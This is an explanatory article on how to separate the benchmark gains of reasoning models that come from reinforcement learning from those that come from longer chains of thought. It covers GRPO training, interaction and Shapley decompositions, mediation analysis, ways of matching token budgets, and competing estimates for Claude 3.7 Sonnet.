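# Can the gains from reinforcement learning and from longer reasoning be separated?

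## How reinforcement learning and longer reasoning arrived together

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, often at length, before it answers. OpenAI previewed the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024, with charts showing that accuracy rose with more training and with more computation per question. DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic had reasoning models by the following spring. These models did far better at competition mathematics and programming than the models they replaced. They differed from the earlier models both in their training, which used reinforcement learning (RL) on problems whose answers a program can check, and in how much more text they wrote per problem. Researchers disagree about how much of the improvement comes from the training and how much from the extra text, and the question may not have one answer.

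A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one and adds it to the text. The computation per token is roughly fixed, so a model that must give the product of 17 and 24 immediately can do little computation before answering. If it first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, it can use those results as input and only has to add them. This intermediate text is called a chain of thought. In 2022, ordinary models already wrote short chains of thought if the user added a phrase like "Let's think step by step". Reasoning models write them without being prompted, and their chains can be tens of thousands of tokens long.

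### One step of training

The best-documented early case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes its training in detail. The researchers started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had learned only to predict the next token of existing text, and applied RL to it directly, without giving it worked solutions to imitate.

Take one mathematics question. The model writes 16 answers to it, with some randomness in the choice of tokens so that the answers differ. A program compares each final result with the correct one and scores it 1 or 0. (A second score checks that the reasoning and the answer sit between the right tags. If all 16 answers pass, it has no effect.) Say 4 of the 16 are right. The average score is then 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), assigns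 each answer an "advantage":

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

That comes to +1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. GRPO then adjusts the model's parameters to make each token of the right answers slightly more probable at its position and each token of the wrong answers slightly less probable, in proportion to the advantage. Limits on the size of each change keep the training stable. Each step of R1-Zero's training covered 32 questions, with 512 answers in total, and the run lasted 10,400 steps.

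The grading is crude. If a right answer contains a blunder halfway through, training makes the blunder more likely along with the rest of the answer. If all 16 answers are right, or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The score also doesn't depend on length, so a correct answer gets a 1 whether it is 200 tokens long or 20,000.

### Longer answers without a reward for length

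R1-Zero's average response nevertheless grew steadily longer during the run, and its chains of thought came to fill hundreds and then thousands of tokens. Over the same run, its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American math competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. On MATH, a standard set of problems with five difficulty levels, accuracy on the easier levels soon reached 90 to 95% and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%.

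Guo and colleagues describe the lengthening as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". This is slightly overstated, because at step 8,200 they doubled the token budget, the most the model may write on a problem, from 32,768 to 65,536. They report that accuracy and length both jumped at that point. The word "wait", rare until then, also spiked after step 8,000. So even this famous curve includes a change of budget as well as training.

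Still, most of the growth came before the doubling, and a simple selection effect can explain much of it. If long answers are right more often than short ones, they make up a larger share of the answers that training reinforces than of the answers the model wrote. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026) work this out exactly for a toy task in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*. The input is a string of numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is their product. Most pretraining examples give only the answer, but a small share *p* also include the running product after each number.

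A network learns the long form easily, since each step is one multiplication. The short form requires the whole product in a single leap, which is very hard to learn from examples. After pretraining, the model therefore reproduces the mixture it saw: with probability *p* it writes a long answer, which is right, and otherwise it writes a short one, which is a coin flip. Let *p* be 10%. Of 100 answers, 10 are long and right, 45 short and right, 45 short and wrong. Now keep only the correct ones and train on those. The long answers are 10 of 55, or 18%. In general one round turns *p* into

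2*p* / (1 + *p*)

which amounts to doubling the odds of a long answer every time. From 10% the share goes to 18, 31, 47, 64, 78 and 88%. Nobody has rewarded length. Long answers are just twice as likely to survive the filter.

There is also a threshold at *p* = 1/3 for a model that always picks its most probable token. The first number in the running product is the first input, and half of the short answers match it. After writing that number, the model can continue, which has weight *p*, or stop, which has weight (1 − *p*)/2. Continuing is more probable once *p* exceeds 1/3. The model scores no better than chance below this threshold and is always right above it, so a gradual change in the mixture produces a sudden change in the score.

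Tsilivis and colleagues prove this for a simplified linear model and a training method that keeps only correct answers. In their experiments, small transformers, the usual architecture of language models, behaved the same way under GRPO. With strings of 50 numbers and a quarter of the examples long, the model was still at chance accuracy after about ten million sequences of pretraining. A few steps of RL raised its accuracy to 100% and lengthened its answers from 1 token to 50. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, on grade-school mathematics with the reasoning deleted from 95% of the examples. RL quickly made its answers longer and raised its accuracy to that of a model trained on the full solutions. The model then kept improving, but its answers no longer resembled the fine-tuning examples, and the doubling argument does not cover that phase.

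The theory assumes that good long solutions are already present but rare. That seems right for R1-Zero. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 MATH questions and found that it wrote "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem" before any RL. They also found that such passages were more common in R1-Zero's answers, but that answers containing them were not necessarily more accurate.

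### When length grows, and when it does not

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, tested what makes chains of thought grow longer in two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They first fine-tuned both on long chains of thought from a stronger model, then ran RL with a plain reward of 1 for a correct answer. The chains grew until many answers ran past the 16,000-token window without finishing, and accuracy fell, at times to nearly zero. They fixed this by rewarding short correct answers more than long correct ones and penalising short wrong answers more than long wrong ones. The results depended heavily on the reward settings. Giving long correct answers a higher reward made length increase sharply. Lowering the reward for being right, relative to the penalty for being wrong, also lengthened the chains. Yeo and colleagues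 interpreted this as learned risk aversion, because the model has to be surer of an answer before stopping is worthwhile.

They then ran RL directly on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, without the fine-tuning on long chains. Its score on MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, rose from 52.0% to 77.4%. Its answers shortened at first and then lengthened again, but they never became longer than the starting model's, so RL can add 25 points without a net increase in length.

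Some of those points may reflect recovered ability rather than new ability. By changing only the template around the question, Liu and colleagues got scores ranging from 0% to 69% from the same starting model on the same 500 problems. When the template suits the model badly, the early part of RL restores an ability that the template had suppressed. The two set-ups differ, so subtracting one score from the other would not measure this effect exactly, but a starting score of 52% is probably too low a baseline.

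Answers can also get longer for reasons that have little to do with reasoning. The version of GRPO that Liu and colleagues analyse averages over the tokens of each answer, so the penalty per token on a wrong answer shrinks as the answer gets longer. Without the averaging, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote much shorter wrong answers and reasoned about as well. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports a compatible finding for a model of that size, whose average answer length rose mainly because its wrong answers got longer, while its correct ones stayed about the same length.

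In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found the opposite effect in a model of 104 billion parameters. Averaging over tokens kept length flat, while summing over them made it grow, because a long correct answer then carries more total weight. The two results may be compatible if the direction depends on how many of the sampled answers are right. Either way, length depends on the choice between averaging and summing, which has no bearing on whether an answer is correct.

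Answers also get longer on questions that don't need it. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) found this even on questions that the model already answered correctly every time, which by the arithmetic above contribute no training signal. Tang and colleagues saw the same effect and call it "length inertia". When they doubled the window from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, answers became nearly twice as long, while reward improved only marginally. The choice of training problems also affects length. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), one model's answers grew longer when it was trained on a mix of two datasets, but their length collapsed when it was trained on just one of the two. In some runs answers get shorter, as they did for both models in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026).

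### What a before-and-after score mixes together

R1-Zero's score on AIME rose by 62 points over training, which changed the model's parameters and also made its responses much longer. The scores alone don't show how well the trained model would do if it had to write short responses, or how well the starting model would do if it wrote longer ones.

In the toy task, the model's long answers were right and its short ones were guesses, both before and after RL. Training therefore didn't improve accuracy at either length. Yet the model's score rose from chance to perfect, and without training it would still be stopping after one token. The gain can be credited to length, because every correct answer beyond the guesses is a long one, or equally to RL, because RL is the reason the model writes long answers. In real models, RL can also raise accuracy at unchanged length, as the Qwen result shows,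 so the share of the gain that comes with longer answers presumably varies from case to case.

The proportions matter first for cost, because a developer pays for training once, while whoever runs the model pays for long answers every time. Guo and colleagues put R1-Zero's RL run at 101,000 GPU hours, or about $202,000 at $2 an hour, not counting the base model. That run produced some 5.3 million answers. If 100 million people each asked a deployed model one question a week, it would write that many in about nine hours. Tang and colleagues' finished trillion-parameter model has three reasoning modes. The low mode averages 2,353 tokens an answer and the high mode 20,817, so a user who always chooses the high mode buys nearly nine times as much text. The high mode raises accuracy on the 2026 AIME from 68.8% to 91.4%, but the medium mode reaches 90.8% with 8,085 tokens.

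Forecasts of AI progress depend on how much of the gain comes from RL training and how much from longer reasoning. If most of it comes from training, the gain should largely carry over to short, cheap answers, and forecasters need to estimate how much further developers can scale RL. If most of it comes from longer reasoning, each further gain makes every answer more expensive, and progress is limited by the supply of chips for running models and by how long people will wait. The philosopher Toby Ord and the research group Epoch AI estimated the split differently from the same results for one Claude model.

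## What it would mean to separate the two gains

Let A(model, tokens) stand for the share of a benchmark's problems that a model gets right with a given number of tokens. Separating training from length takes at least four values of A, because there are two models (the starting model and the trained one) and each needs a score at two lengths. Here is an invented example:

| | Short answers | Long answers |
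|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20% | 30% |
| Trained model | 40% | 80% |

A before-and-after comparison uses only the 20% and 80% scores, which gives a gain of 60 points. To fill in the other two cells, researchers have to get the starting model to reason at length and the trained model to reason briefly, which neither does by default.

### Dividing the 60 points

Suppose training and longer answers together raise a model's accuracy from 20% to 80%. If we count training first, it raises accuracy on short answers from 20% to 40%, and longer answers then raise it to 80%, so training gets 20 points and length gets 40. If we count length first, longer answers raise the starting model's accuracy from 20% to 30%, and training then raises it to 80%, so length gets 10 points and training gets 50. Both calculations are correct, but training accounts for a third of the gain in the first and five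 sixths in the second.

The two orders disagree because each cause makes the other more effective. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, a guide for epidemiologists, measure this interaction by taking the effect of both causes together and subtracting the effect of each one alone. That simplifies to

A(trained, long) − A(trained, short) − A(starting, long) + A(starting, short)

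which here is 80 − 40 − 30 + 20 = 30 points. So training alone is worth 20 points, length alone is worth 10, and the other 30 appear only when both are present. Whichever cause comes second collects all 30.

Each order fits a practical decision. Someone who already has the trained model and is deciding whether to pay for longer answers should expect a gain of 40 points from them. Someone who already gets long answers from the starting model and is deciding whether to train it should expect a gain of 50 points from training. But these gains add up to 90 points, so they can't both be shares of a 60-point gain.

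A common compromise is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game. It averages each cause's contribution over all the orders. Training gets (20 + 50)/2 = 35 points and length gets (40 + 10)/2 = 25, which splits the interaction equally between them. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) recommends the method to economists and lists four properties that no other rule has together: the contributions add up to the total; the order of the causes makes no difference; a cause that never changes the outcome gets nothing; and the rule is linear, so the contributions for a combination of outcomes are the same combination of the separate contributions.

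Linearity sounds like a technicality, but it rules out a tempting alternative. One could divide the 30 points in proportion to what each cause does alone, 20 to 10, which would give training 40 points in all and length 20. Now suppose that the benchmark is half algebra and half geometry:

| | Starting, short | Starting, long | Trained, short | Trained, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 20% | 20% | 60% | 60% |
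| Geometry | 20% | 40% | 20% | 100% |
| Average | 20% | 30% | 40% | 80% |

In algebra only training matters, so it gets all 40 points. In geometry training alone does nothing, so the proportional rule gives all 80 points to length. Averaging the two halves gives training 20 points and length 40, but applying the same rule to the whole benchmark gives training 40 and length 20. The Shapley value gives training 35 and length 25 whether we average the halves or use the whole benchmark.

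Still, the Shapley value splits the interaction equally between training and length, a convention that can't be checked against data. The result also depends on how many causes we count. If we count training as two causes, a set of problems and an algorithm, neither of which does anything without the other, the 30 points of interaction split into thirds. Length's credit then drops from 25 points to 20, although no score has changed. Audoly and colleagues describe an extension that keeps related causes together as a group, which would restore the 25 points, but someone still has to choose the groups.

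### Percentage points or odds

The size of an interaction also depends on the units. In a different example, the starting model scores 50% with short answers and 80% with long ones, while the trained model scores 80% and 94%. In percentage points, the interaction is 94 − 80 − 80 + 50 = −16, which suggests that training and length partly duplicate each other. Converted to odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one), the same four scores are 1, 4, 4 and about 16. Training multiplies the odds by about four at either length, and length multiplies them by about four for either model. The interaction is therefore about zero in log-odds, where multiplying becomes adding.

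In real data, an interaction can even be positive on one scale and negative on another. VanderWeele and Knol give the risk of lung cancer as 0.11% for people exposed to neither asbestos nor smoking, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.50% with both. The interaction is positive by subtraction, because the two together add about 3 percentage points more than the sum of their separate effects. It is negative by division, because together they multiply the baseline risk by about 41, while the product of their separate effects is about 53. VanderWeele and Knol also note that if both causes have any effect, they must interact on at least one of these two scales, so we learn very little from being told only that training and length interact.

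There is a good case for using percentage points when making a decision. In another of VanderWeele and Knol's examples, a drug raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group of patients and from 4% to 10% in another. The ratio is 2.5 in both, but 100 doses cure three extra people in the first group and six in the second. Similarly, someone with a limited supply of tokens should care about the number of extra problems solved.

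The case against is that a score usually stands in for something else. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argued that in memory experiments the probability of a correct response is interesting only for what it reveals about an underlying process, and that conclusions require some account of how the two are related. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate this with two groups of people, one of which learned a word list more thoroughly than the other. Over two days, both groups' recall falls by the same number of percentage points. But if recall rises along an S-shaped curve with the information in memory, equal drops in recall can correspond to unequal losses of information. Benchmarks have the same weakness. If a test contains many problems just beyond the reach of a model that scores 40%, a small improvement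 in ability will produce a large jump in score, and there is no agreed scale for measuring ability itself.

Loftus's main result, as Wagenmakers and colleagues restate it, is that an order-preserving change of scale can remove any interaction unless the lines on the graph cross. The 30-point interaction in the first table can therefore be removed. Relabelling 20%, 30%, 40% and 80% as 0, 1, 2 and 3 keeps their order, and training then adds 2 at both lengths while length adds 1 for both models. The labels 0, 1, 9 and 10 also remove the interaction, but with them training adds 9 and length adds 1. Depending on the labels, training's share of the total gain can be anything from just over half to nearly all. Removing the interaction makes the split the same whether training or length is added first, but it doesn't determine the split.

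### When training helps at one budget and hurts at another

No change of scale can remove the interaction if training raises accuracy at a short budget and lowers it at a long one, as Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, found in small models trained under a token limit. The proof is short. Suppose there were an order-preserving scale *f* on which the two effects simply added up:

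*f*(A(model, tokens)) = *g*(model) + *h*(tokens)

When the two models have the same budget, their *h* terms are equal and cancel, so the difference in *f* is *g*(trained) − *g*(starting) at both the short and the long budget. Because *f* preserves order, this difference must be positive at the short budget, where training helps, and negative at the long budget, where training hurts. It can't be both, so no such *f* exists. The same argument works if training helps at one budget and has no effect at the other, since the difference would then have to be both positive and zero.

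One can still compute shares in such a case. Say the starting model scores 10% with short answers and 80% with long ones, while the trained model scores 40% and 60%. Training adds 30 points at the short budget and removes 20 at the long one, so its Shapley share is the average, +5 points. That figure describes training poorly at either budget, since it doesn't show that the trained model is better for a user with few tokens and the starting model is better for a user with many.

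### Length as a result of training

The analysis so far has treated training and length as if each could be changed separately, but training can itself change length. In the toy task from Tsilivis and colleagues, short answers score 50% and long ones 100%, both before and after training. Training and length therefore don't interact, and the split is the same whichever is changed first. The whole 50-point gain counts as a gain from length, even though the answers got longer only because of the training.

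Statisticians call a variable like this a mediator, because the first cause changes it and it in turn changes the outcome. Training can affect accuracy both through length and directly, by making the reasoning better at a given length. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) defines both effects without assuming that they add up to the total effect. In the first table, suppose that the starting model writes short answers and the trained model writes long ones when no length is set.

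| Effect of training | Comparison | Size in points |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Trained model at its own length, against starting model at its own length | 80 − 20 = 60 |
| Controlled direct | Both models at a length that the experimenter picks | 20 (short) or 50 (long) |
| Natural direct | Both models at the starting model's usual length | 40 − 20 = 20 |
| Natural indirect | Starting model at the trained model's usual length, against starting model at its own | 30 − 20 = 10 |

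The fixed-budget gain is a controlled direct effect, which can differ from a natural direct effect. Pearl illustrates the difference with a drug that works only in combination with aspirin and a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug. The natural direct effect is zero, because it is measured with aspirin at its untreated level of zero, where the drug does nothing. If a doctor gives the patient aspirin with or without the drug, the controlled direct effect is positive. Similarly, training might teach a model to check its work, which helps in a 20,000-token answer but not in a 200-token one.

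In the table, the natural direct and indirect effects add up to 30 points, half of the total. Pearl proves that they add up to the total when all the relationships are linear. His general rule is that the total equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. The trained model loses 40 points when it goes from long answers back to short ones, so the total is 20 − (−40) = 60. The total also equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change, which gives 10 − (−50) = 60. These two calculations are the training-first and length-first splits again, so mediation analysis still requires choosing an order.

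The gap between the total effect and the sum of its parts can be arbitrarily large. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Dana Mackenzie of a drug that activates a protein and then attacks the disease together with it. Neither the drug nor the activated protein works alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the patient recovers.

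*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* warns against measuring the direct effect at one budget and calling the rest of the total indirect, because the remainder has no meaningful causal interpretation when the cause and the mediator interact. In the table, the remainder would be 40 points or 10, depending on which budget the experimenter picked.

Tyler VanderWeele's alternative is to report four components rather than assign the interaction to one of two. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* sets out the formulas. With short answers as the reference length, the 60 points consist of a controlled direct effect of 20, a pure indirect effect of 10, a mediated interaction of 30 and a reference interaction of zero. The mediated interaction arises because training both lengthens the answers and makes the extra length more useful. With long answers as the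 reference, the controlled direct effect becomes 50 and the reference interaction becomes −30, while the other two components do not change. This is more informative than a two-way split, but it does not give a single percentage.

When reinforcement learning and reasoning length interact, the total effect, the controlled direct effect at each budget, and each natural effect are still well defined. But there is no longer a single direct effect that holds at every length, or an indirect effect that makes up the rest of the total.

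A natural direct effect is easier to measure in models than in patients. Measuring it in patients requires knowing what each would have done untreated, and Pearl points out that researchers can rarely test the same people with and without treatment. Researchers can keep the starting model, give it and the trained model the same problem, and stop the trained model at the length the starting model used. Making the starting model write as much as the trained one is harder, because the different ways of doing it give different scores.

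### Ways of matching tokens

The simplest way to compare two models at the same length is to give them the same cap and score any unfinished answer as wrong. But models with the same cap can still write very different amounts. With a cap of 64,000 tokens, Zavidnyi and colleagues' starting model, a small Qwen, averaged 27,300 tokens on AIME problems. It averaged 5,000 after training with a 4,000-token limit, and 6,200 after training with an 8,000-token limit. A comparison "at 64,000 tokens" would therefore be between the starting model and a trained model that writes about a fifth as much.

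Tight caps cause a different problem. With 4,000 tokens, the starting model ran out of room on every AIME problem and on 96% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its scores at that cap mostly reflect unfinished responses, even to questions it may well have been able to answer.

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced budget forcing, a way to control how long a model reasons, along with s1-32B, a model trained on 1,000 worked examples. When the model reaches its limit, the software inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, optionally followed by "Final Answer:", and the model has to give its best guess. To make the model reason for longer, the software blocks that marker and appends "Wait", and the model continues, often by rechecking its work. This raised s1-32B's score on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%. The gains flattened out by the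 sixth "Wait", and blocking the marker too often can send the model into repetitive loops.

The rule can change results substantially. When Zavidnyi and colleagues forced their starting model to answer at 4,000 tokens, its accuracy rose by 8.9 points on AIME, 14.5 on the programming test LiveCodeBench, and 56.2 on GPQA Diamond. Blind guessing among GPQA's four options would explain less than half of that last increase. The fixed-budget gain from training could therefore shrink by as much as 56 points on GPQA just because the experimenter asked for an answer at the token limit.

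Forcing an answer introduces its own bias, because the model had no warning that it would be interrupted. A person who knows that an exam lasts ten minutes works differently from one who expects an hour and is stopped after ten minutes. Stating the limit in the prompt gives the model warning but works badly. Muennighoff and colleagues found that s1-32B kept to a stated token limit in only two of five test runs, because it can't count tokens reliably. When they limited the number of reasoning steps instead, it wrote fewer, longer steps and used about as many tokens as before. Zavidnyi and colleagues found that models not trained on such instructions largely ignore them.

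Another approach is to match the average number of tokens the models use per problem. This is closest to what a user pays for, but models with the same average can divide their tokens very differently. One model might write 5,000 tokens on every problem, while another writes 1,000 on the easy nine tenths and 41,000 on the hard tenth. If the second model does better, matching by the average attributes the gain to training, which taught the model how to divide its tokens among problems. Matching problem by problem would attribute the gain to length, at least on the hard problems.

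Whichever quantity is matched, the experimenter has to set it directly, because selecting answers that happen to have the right length can give the opposite result. Muennighoff and colleagues also tried selection, sampling from s1-32B repeatedly until every answer was under a chosen limit. At 3,500 tokens, this took an average of 655 attempts per answer. Accuracy fell as they relaxed the limit, whereas with budget forcing it rose with the number of tokens. They suggest that answers tend to be short when the model was on the right track from the start, and long when it made mistakes and had to backtrack. A chart of accuracy against observed length would therefore make longer reasoning look harmful, even in a model that benefits from it.

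Finally, one can match total computation. *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares methods by the number of arithmetic operations they need. This allows comparisons between very different methods, such as one long chain of thought and many short ones followed by a vote. It also counts work that token totals leave out, such as a second model grading partial solutions. But it doesn't fix the length of any one chain, and total computation and chain length aren't interchangeable. Muennighoff and colleagues let the model from which they had made s1-32B answer each question up to 64 times and took the most common answer, and it still did worse than s1-32B. Matching total computation tests whether training beats the best other use of the same hardware, which is a sensible question but has little to do with how long the model reasons.

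### Which questions have answers

Once the benchmark and matching rule are specified, an experiment can measure how much training adds at 8,000 tokens, or how much another 8,000 tokens add for a particular model. In the first table, training adds 20 points for short answers and 50 for long ones, while longer answers add 10 points for the starting model and 40 for the trained one. Another laboratory could check these results.

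The experiment alone can't determine what share of the gain is due to training. That also requires a scale and, unless the effects add up on that scale, an order in which to count them or a rule for averaging over orders. In percentage points alone, the rules above gave training 20, 35, 40 and 50 of the 60 points. Geneticists and economists met the same difficulty much earlier, in disputes over heritability and growth accounting. An honest answer might be the range from 20 to 50 points, which shows how much depends on the interaction. If the interaction is small, the range is narrow and nearly answers the question.

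Even the range requires all four cells. The starting model with long answers is the cell most likely to be missing, because that model doesn't produce long answers without intervention. With the other three cells, we can compute only the training-first split, which assigns all of the interaction to length by default.

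## Two answers from one dataset on Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. It can answer directly or reason at length first, in a mode called extended thinking. The same model does both, according to Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), so outsiders could vary the length of its reasoning without changing the model. They could also compare it with its predecessor, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no such mode.

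Epoch AI tested both models on three benchmarks: MATH level 5 (the hardest level), GPQA Diamond, and OTIS Mock AIME (45 problems that students wrote to imitate the real AIME). In August 2025, Epoch AI's Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated from the results that reasoning training and longer reasoning had contributed about equally to the improvement. Two months later, Ord used the same data in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* and attributed between 63% and 92% of the improvement to longer reasoning, depending on the benchmark.

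### Converting scores into training compute

Ho and Berg measured the improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without a given technique. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) had used this unit in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* to compare techniques, such as prompting methods and tool use, that help on different tasks.

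To convert a reasoning model's benchmark score into a compute gain, Ho and Berg fit an S-shaped curve to the scores of the company's non-reasoning models at different amounts of training compute. They read off how much compute the curve requires for the reasoning model's score, then divide by the compute used to train its non-reasoning counterpart. Suppose the non-reasoning models score 20%, 50% and 80% after using 1, 10 and 100 units of compute. If the counterpart used 10 units and scored 50%, and the reasoning model scores 80%, the gain is 100/10, or 10x.

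To split the gain, they use the reasoning model's score with thinking turned off. Say this is 67%, which the curve reaches at about 32 units. Training is then worth 32/10 = 3.2x, and thinking is worth the remaining 100/32, or about 3.1x. Because these factors multiply and are nearly equal, the gain splits almost evenly, even though training raised the score by 17 points and thinking by 13.

Ho and Berg estimated a gain of roughly 9x on GPQA Diamond for OpenAI's o1 over GPT-4o. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, their estimates ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central value of about 10x. About half of that central gain (on a multiplicative scale) was already present with thinking off.

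The steepness of the fitted curve affects the size of the compute-equivalent gain but not how it divides between reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. On a logistic curve, the usual S shape, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the log-odds of a right answer. So if the older model lies on the curve, each factor's share of the compute-equivalent gain equals its share of the rise in log-odds.

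If it doesn't, the split changes. Suppose the model that scored 50% had actually used 20 units of compute, twice what the curve implies. The total gain would then be 5x. Thinking would still be worth about 3.1x, so the whole error would fall on training, which would be worth only 1.6x, less than a third of the total on a multiplicative scale. This matters for Claude because outsiders have to estimate how much compute Anthropic used. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, from January 2025, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, gave the cost of training 3.5 Sonnet only as "a few $10M's".

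Ho and Berg call their estimates highly uncertain. They also point out that the "training" part of their split already includes responses that are somewhat longer. With thinking off, 3.7 Sonnet still wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet, and extended thinking multiplied that by another 10 to 20.

The model writes so much with its thinking turned off because it can still reason in the answer itself. The setting only removes the separate block of reasoning before the answer. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* describes the standard mode as more concise and as not showing its work, but the Mock AIME prompt, which Epoch AI's *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025* reproduces, told every model to solve the problem step by step and show its work.

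### Ord's trend line

Ord plotted 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy at its various settings against the average number of tokens it generated, using a logarithmic scale for tokens. The points lay close to a straight line. Ord extended the line back to 3.5 Sonnet's token count to estimate 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy at that length. The difference between this estimate and 3.5 Sonnet's score is the fixed-budget gain, which Ord calls the "RL boost". The rest of the improvement is the lengthening gain.

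The table combines Ord's gains with the scores in Epoch AI's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet*. The middle column of scores is the older model's score plus the RL boost.

| | 3.5 Sonnet | 3.7 Sonnet, same length | 3.7 Sonnet, long reasoning | Fixed-budget gain | Lengthening gain | Length's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 57% | 63% | 91% | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55% | 64% | 79% | 9 | 15 | 63% |
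| OTIS Mock AIME | 8% | 12% | 57% | 4 | 45 | 92% |

(Epoch lists 58% for the last of the long-reasoning scores. The difference is presumably rounding.)

On MATH, the lengthening gain required up to 30 times as many tokens, and on GPQA Diamond more than 10 times as many.

The straight line has some independent support, since Anthropic also found that 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on mathematics questions rises with the logarithm of its thinking tokens. But nobody ran 3.7 Sonnet at 3.5 Sonnet's length, so the middle column is an extrapolation. It extends the line by only a factor of two or three in tokens, but a model forced to be that brief might do worse than the line predicts.

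The Mock AIME row is the least reliable. It has 45 problems, so 4 points is less than two problems, and the standard error of a score of 8% is about 4 points if each problem counts once. We can't tell from this data whether training produced a small gain at fixed length or none. The 45-point gain from length is far too large to be noise.

### Why the answers differ

The two answers may differ because Ho and Berg used compute-equivalent gains and Ord used percentage points. Ho and Berg also attributed everything that 3.7 Sonnet gained in standard mode, with thinking off, to training, while Ord attributed only what it would have gained at 3.5 Sonnet's output length.

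We can estimate the effect of each choice from Ord's figures. Assume that on all three benchmarks 3.7 Sonnet writes 2.5 times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet with thinking off, and 30 times as many with long thinking. Assume also that the standard mode lies on Ord's line. On MATH, the line rises 28 points over the 30-fold increase. A 2.5-fold increase covers 27% of that distance on a logarithmic axis, which is worth 7.5 points. If we count those points as training, its gain goes from 6 points to 13.5, or 40% of the total. The same calculation for the other benchmarks, and in log-odds as well as points, gives these shares for training:

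| | Same length, points (Ord) | Same length, log-odds | Thinking off, points | Thinking off, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 18% | 12% | 40% | 29% |
| GPQA Diamond | 37% | 33% | 54% | 49% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 8% | 17% | 33% | 48% |
| Average | 21% | 21% | 42% | 42% |

Changing the unit raises some rows and lowers others but leaves the average the same. Changing how the standard mode is treated doubles the average. The last column is closest to Ho and Berg's method, and its 42% is not far from their "roughly even" split, given how rough the inputs are. So most of the disagreement comes from the extra tokens that 3.7 Sonnet writes with thinking off, which Ho and Berg counted as training and Ord counted as length.

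The shape of the trend line matters mainly on Mock AIME. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so the true curve must flatten near the bottom, and a straight line probably puts 3.7 Sonnet's short-answer score too low. Under the assumptions above, the model scores about 24% with thinking off and 57% with long thinking. At 3.5 Sonnet's answer length, a logistic curve through those two points gives about 16%, compared with 12% for the straight line. That doubles the gain from training to 8 points, but longer reasoning still adds 41. Ord also tried S-shaped curves and reports that the RL boost remained much the smaller part of the gain with all of them.

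### Whether 3.7 Sonnet is 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training

Both calculations assume that the two models differ only in reasoning training. Ho and Berg thought this plausible because Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) describes the standard mode as "an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet". But the upgrade also included newer training data. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists an end date of April 2024 for 3.5 Sonnet's training data and November 2024 for 3.7 Sonnet's. Training on problems with checkable answers doesn't add seven months of web pages, so Anthropic must have either continued the older model's pretraining or started from a different base model.

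The reported costs don't show whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet had its own training run or extended 3.5 Sonnet's. Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, that 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which is about what Amodei said of 3.5 Sonnet. Those figures fit two separate runs of similar size, but they also fit a single run with a cheap extension if the figure for 3.7 Sonnet includes the cost of training 3.5 Sonnet.

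Ord foresaw the problem and said that if 3.7 Sonnet's base model had other improvements, "that would only help my main conclusion", because they would inflate the apparent RL boost. Suppose the real starting model, just before reasoning training, would have scored 60% on MATH at 3.5 Sonnet's length. RL would then account for only 3 of the 6 points. The gain from lengthening would still be 28 points, or 90% of the 31 points between the real starting model and 3.7 Sonnet.

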